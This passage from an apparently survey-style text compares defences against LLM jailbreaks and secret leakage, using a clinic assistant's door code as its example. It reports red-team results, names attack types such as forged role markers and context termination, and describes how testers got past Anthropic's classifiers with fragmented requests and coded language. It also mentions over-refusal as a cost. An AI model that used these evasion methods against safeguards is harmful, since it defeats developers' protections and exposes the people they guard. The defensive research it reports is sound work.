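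Developers can instead train a model to weigh an instruction by who wrote it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposes teaching a model to do something similar by following the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. If a visitor asks the clinic's assistant to answer in French, the model should comply because the request doesn't conflict with the clinic's instructions. It should refuse a request for the door code, which does conflict with them.

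In an earlier defence, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. Its method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with larger penalties for more serious violations. For example, letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules carries a larger penalty than a conflict between two low levels.

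This training should help protect secrets. Whether it helps against jailbreaks depends on where the safety rules rank. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers strengthen the instruction hierarchy. But anyone using a model through its API can write the system prompt, and some of the jailbreaks they tested put a persona there because models give that text more weight. A hierarchy that only ranked the system prompt above user messages would help this attacker.

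The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model's training gives text more influence once it has a privileged label. The better a model learns the hierarchy, the more an attacker gains by forging a label. This may be why forged role markers worked much better on the larger Llama model, though nobody has tested that explanation. The application therefore has to strip forged labels from tool outputs as well as visitors' messages.

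A hierarchy also does nothing when no instructions conflict, as when the clinic forgets to tell the assistant to protect the code.

### Safety classifiers

The strongest published results against jailbreaks come from classifiers that run alongside the chat model. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned the list into a filter:

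1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them as known kinds of jailbreak. A model also generates new attacks.
3. Two classifiers train on the results and on a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One checks the prompt and the other checks the reply.

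After each token the chat model writes, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no one got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic evaluated a different version, meant for practical use, with automated tests instead. This version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. With its classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them.

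Later human testing found weaknesses in the design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on a system of the 2025 type, and four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions. Some attacks scattered a request in fragments through harmless text. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. These disguises can also make the model less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative drops (the "jailbreak tax") of 56% and 34%.

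Cunningham and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the prompt classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt, so coded language is easier to spot. They then arranged classifiers in a *cascade*, where a cheap one screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. A false alarm at the cheap stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so that stage can afford to be oversensitive. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes

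$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of the chat model's activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the chat model has already produced.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
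|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure, though the paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the plain cascade's rate they would have found about 1.7, so we can't conclude from this test that the probe made the system safer. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence of a security gain, although the bounties and questions changed between tests.

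Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in this testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the plain cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has also beaten Anthropic's classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own table gives only 0.073% for the 2025 design. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps the choice of thresholds.

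Any classifier threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier still yields nothing dangerous. It made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5, even before the update that followed Amazon's report. When Fable 5 blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead, so false alarms are less disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms.

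Several filters protect better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a separate classifier worked best. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the prompt, the model's reasoning and the reply because one layer can catch attacks that another misses.

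These classifiers do little to protect the door code, because a constitution lists content that is dangerous whoever reads it, which a four-digit code is not. They can also stop a reply too late. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one attack looked universal until Anthropic found the error. A door code takes about two tokens, so even a very short delay would let it through.

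### Hardened prompts and input filters

The clinic can't retrain the model, but it can change how its application presents text to the model. Evertz and colleagues tried five such defences in the secret-key game. Two mark off the visitor's message, one with random characters and the other with XML tags, so the model can distinguish it from the system prompt. The other three screen the message. One asks GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the message is malicious, one uses Meta's PromptGuard (a small classifier trained on attacks), and one rejects text with a perplexity above 1,000.

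On average, leakage fell from 14.6% to 8.5% on the 8B model and from 22.4% to 12.5% on the 70B model. The effect varied a lot between attacks.

| Attack | 8B, undefended | 8B, defended | 70B, undefended | 70B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignoring | 91% | 0% | 81% | 36.6% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 52% | 18% | 1% | 3.8% |
| Refusal suppression | 40% | 33.4% | 49% | 22.2% |
| Forged role markers | 3% | 0.2% | 82% | 36.8% |
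| Payload splitting | 1% | 7.8% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Context termination | 0% | 39.6% | 0% | 2% |

On the 8B model, the whole improvement came from reduced leakage under the context-ignoring attack. Excluding that attack, average leakage rose slightly, from 8.8% to 9.1%. Context termination, which pretends that the previous task is finished, never worked on the undefended 8B model but worked 39.6% of the time on the defended one. Perhaps the extra markers around the visitor's text made the false ending more convincing, but this explanation is hard to check because the published figures don't separate the five defences.

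An attacker would choose whichever attack works best. By that measure, the defences cut leakage from 91% to 39.6% on the smaller model and from 82% to 36.8% on the larger. These figures may still overstate the protection, because the attacks weren't designed to get around the defences, and defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

Agarwal and colleagues measured similar defences one at a time. With no defence, their two-message attack succeeded 82.2% of the time on commercial models and 92.7% on open ones. Telling the model to treat the prompt as sensitive cut the success rate by about 50 percentage points on commercial models but raised it by 4.6 points on open ones. XML tags raised both rates slightly. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the attack's first message more effective, probably because the examples could also be leaked.

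Another defence had a cheaper model rewrite each message as a plain question before the assistant read it. This almost eliminated leaks from the attacker's first message, which contained a real question that the rewriter could keep. It worked less well on the second, which contained only the attack. The rewriter added few tokens but made users wait for an extra model call. Combining all seven defences cut the attack's final success rate to 5.3% on commercial models, but only to 59.8% on open ones. The models date from early 2024, so this gap may have changed.

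Screening messages can stop both jailbreaks and leaks, because attackers disguise the two kinds of request in similar ways. It doesn't help when an agent overshares in response to a request that contains nothing suspicious, such as the receptionist's request to write a letter.

### How firmly to word the order

Telling the model not to reveal the door code is easy and stops many simple attacks. In the email experiment by Evertz and colleagues, a similar instruction prevented most leaks until the attacker adapted.

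*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found that a secret was easier to infer from Claude Opus 4.6's harmless replies when the privacy instructions were longer. The decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained got 5.4% of the secret's digits right under a one-line request for privacy, 43.3% under a standard instruction of a few sentences, and 64.3% under a long, formal policy. These figures are rough because the experiment used only ten held-out secrets and one random seed.

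The clinic therefore has to weigh two kinds of attacker. Someone who asks for the code needs only a text box, while someone who decodes it must first send the model thousands of queries. The first is much more likely, so if the code has to stay in the prompt, an instruction to protect it is probably worth including. How long that instruction should be is less clear, because the experiments on asking and on decoding used different wordings.

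Fairoze and colleagues argue that a real fix would make the model's replies statistically independent of the secret. For a short number, a developer might train the model to write it exactly as often as any other number. But for free text, such as a doctor's notes, nobody can list every phrase that the secret might affect.

### Searching replies for the secret

The clinic knows its own door code, so a few lines of ordinary software can block any reply that contains "4271". The check takes almost no compute, and no prompt can turn it off because it doesn't follow instructions.

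But the filter fails in the same ways as the substring test that researchers use to count leaks. It misses a code that the model encodes or describes, and it can block an honest reply. Zhang and colleagues got past a similar filter most easily with stronger models, so such filters may become less effective as models improve. A blocked reply also reveals information. If a visitor asks for lists of numbers and one list never arrives, that list probably contains the code.

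To protect patients' records, an exact filter would need a complete list of strings to search for, which the clinic doesn't have. Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025) point out in *LeakSealer* that such a filter would be easy to build if someone could define all the sensitive information in advance, but that nobody can. Asking another language model to judge each reply requires no list, but doubles the number of model calls.

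Their alternative is a small classifier trained on past conversations. To label the training data, they group similar exchanges, ask a person to mark one example from each group as safe or harmful, and apply that label to the rest of the group. On a test of leaked personal data that they built, the classifier scored 0.97 on a measure that combines missed leaks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier, scored 0.84. A detector like this can recognise a diagnosis in a reply, but determining whether the reply should contain one would also require information about who is reading.

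### Keeping the secret out of reach

The clinic's best option is still to delete the door code from the assistant's instructions. If an assistant has to pass on a secret but doesn't need to use it, the application can give it a placeholder instead. The model writes "[door code]" in a message to a new nurse, and the software fills in the digits after checking that the recipient is on the staff list.

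A placeholder doesn't work for a test result that the model has to explain, but the clinic can still enforce access outside the model. The patient logs in, and the server links that identity to the conversation. When the model requests a test result, the database ignores any name the model supplies and returns only the logged-in patient's records. Even if a visitor convinced the model that they were another patient's doctor, the database would not return that patient's records. This also protects against inference from harmless replies, because other patients' records never enter the context.

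This defence requires mostly ordinary engineering and causes some inconvenience for people without an account. It protects less when an agent works for the receptionist, because the agent can open everything the receptionist can. The database handles a request the same way whether it came from the receptionist or from a stranger's email. It also can't stop the agent from mentioning counselling in a letter to an employer, since the receptionist is allowed to read the counselling record.

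### Tracking where data may go

To protect an agent like this, software has to control what happens to information after the agent has read it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by dividing the work:

1. One model reads only the receptionist's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch this morning's emails, summarise them and display the summary.
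2. Another model reads the emails but has no tools. It can only hand a result, such as a summary or a date, back to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before any tool acts, the software checks the action against a policy.

A stranger's email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The record of permitted readers also restricts where data can go. If $R(a)$ is the set of people who may read $a$, then anything made from both $a$ and $b$ has the readers

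$$R(a, b) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

Everyone may read the clinic's opening hours, but only staff may read the door code, so only staff may read a message that draws on both. The software would refuse to send that message to a stranger even if the model had spelled out or translated the code, because the restriction depends on the data the message draws on rather than its wording. A filter that searches for the code as "4271" would miss it in either form.

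With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and was guaranteed to keep to its policies. This is a fairly small loss of usefulness for a guarantee that holds however persuasive the attacker is. But someone has to write the policies, and the guarantee is only as good as they are. Some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", don't suit a fixed plan. A malicious email can also still make the agent's summary wrong, even if it can't make the agent send anything.

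Strict tracking would be no use for the website assistant if the door code stayed in its system prompt. Every token of every reply depends on the whole context, including the code, so the software would have to mark every reply as staff-only. Fairoze and colleagues make a similar point when they call leakage an architectural problem. As long as a secret is in the context, the text the model writes can carry information about it.

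### Why harmful knowledge is harder to lock away

The door code is in one place, so software can control access to it. A model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry is spread through its parameters, mixed with the chemistry it uses to help students, so there is no file to delete or database request to refuse. CaMeL doesn't help either, because the program the model writes carries out the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

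The nearest counterpart is to restrict who can use the model at all, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This form of access control is blunt because people without access lose the model's harmless abilities too.

A developer can also remove dangerous documents from the training data, since a jailbreak can't recover what the model never learned. But the developer has to do this before training, so it can't fix a model already in use. A broad filter removes useful science too, while a narrow one may leave enough for the model to work out what is missing. An attacker can also paste the missing documents into the prompt or have an agent look for them online.

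Unlearning can be applied to a finished model, but it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded. The decomposition attack by Glukhov and colleagues suggested that a model can keep information it no longer gives when asked directly. Both methods are probably most valuable for models with downloadable weights, where anyone can switch off the classifiers and train away the refusals.

### The defences compared

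In the table, "attacks on secrets" means attempts to make the model state or send a secret, and "leaks without an attack" covers oversharing and inference from harmless replies.

| Defence | Jailbreaks | Attacks on secrets | Leaks without an attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Helps | Little evidence | No | Over-refusal |
| Instruction hierarchy | Helps if safety rules rank highest | Helps if the labels are right | No | Forged labels become more powerful |
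| Safety classifiers | Best published results | Little, unless trained on leaks | No | False refusals, some computing |
| Hardened prompts and input filters | Partly | Partly, but can make some attacks work better | No | Small, plus delay if another model checks or rewrites messages |
| Order to keep the secret | No | Stops many simple attempts | Reduces oversharing, but can make inference easier | Less helpful replies |
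| Search for the known secret | No | Exact copies only | Exact copies only | Some honest replies blocked |
| Secret kept out of the context | No | Yes | Yes | The model can't use the secret |
| Access control outside the model | No | Yes, for data the user may not see | Yes, for data the user may not see | Logins and permissions |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL) | No | Yes, where the policies are right | Partly | Fewer completed tasks, policies to write |
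| Filtered training data or unlearning | Partly | No | No | Lost harmless knowledge |
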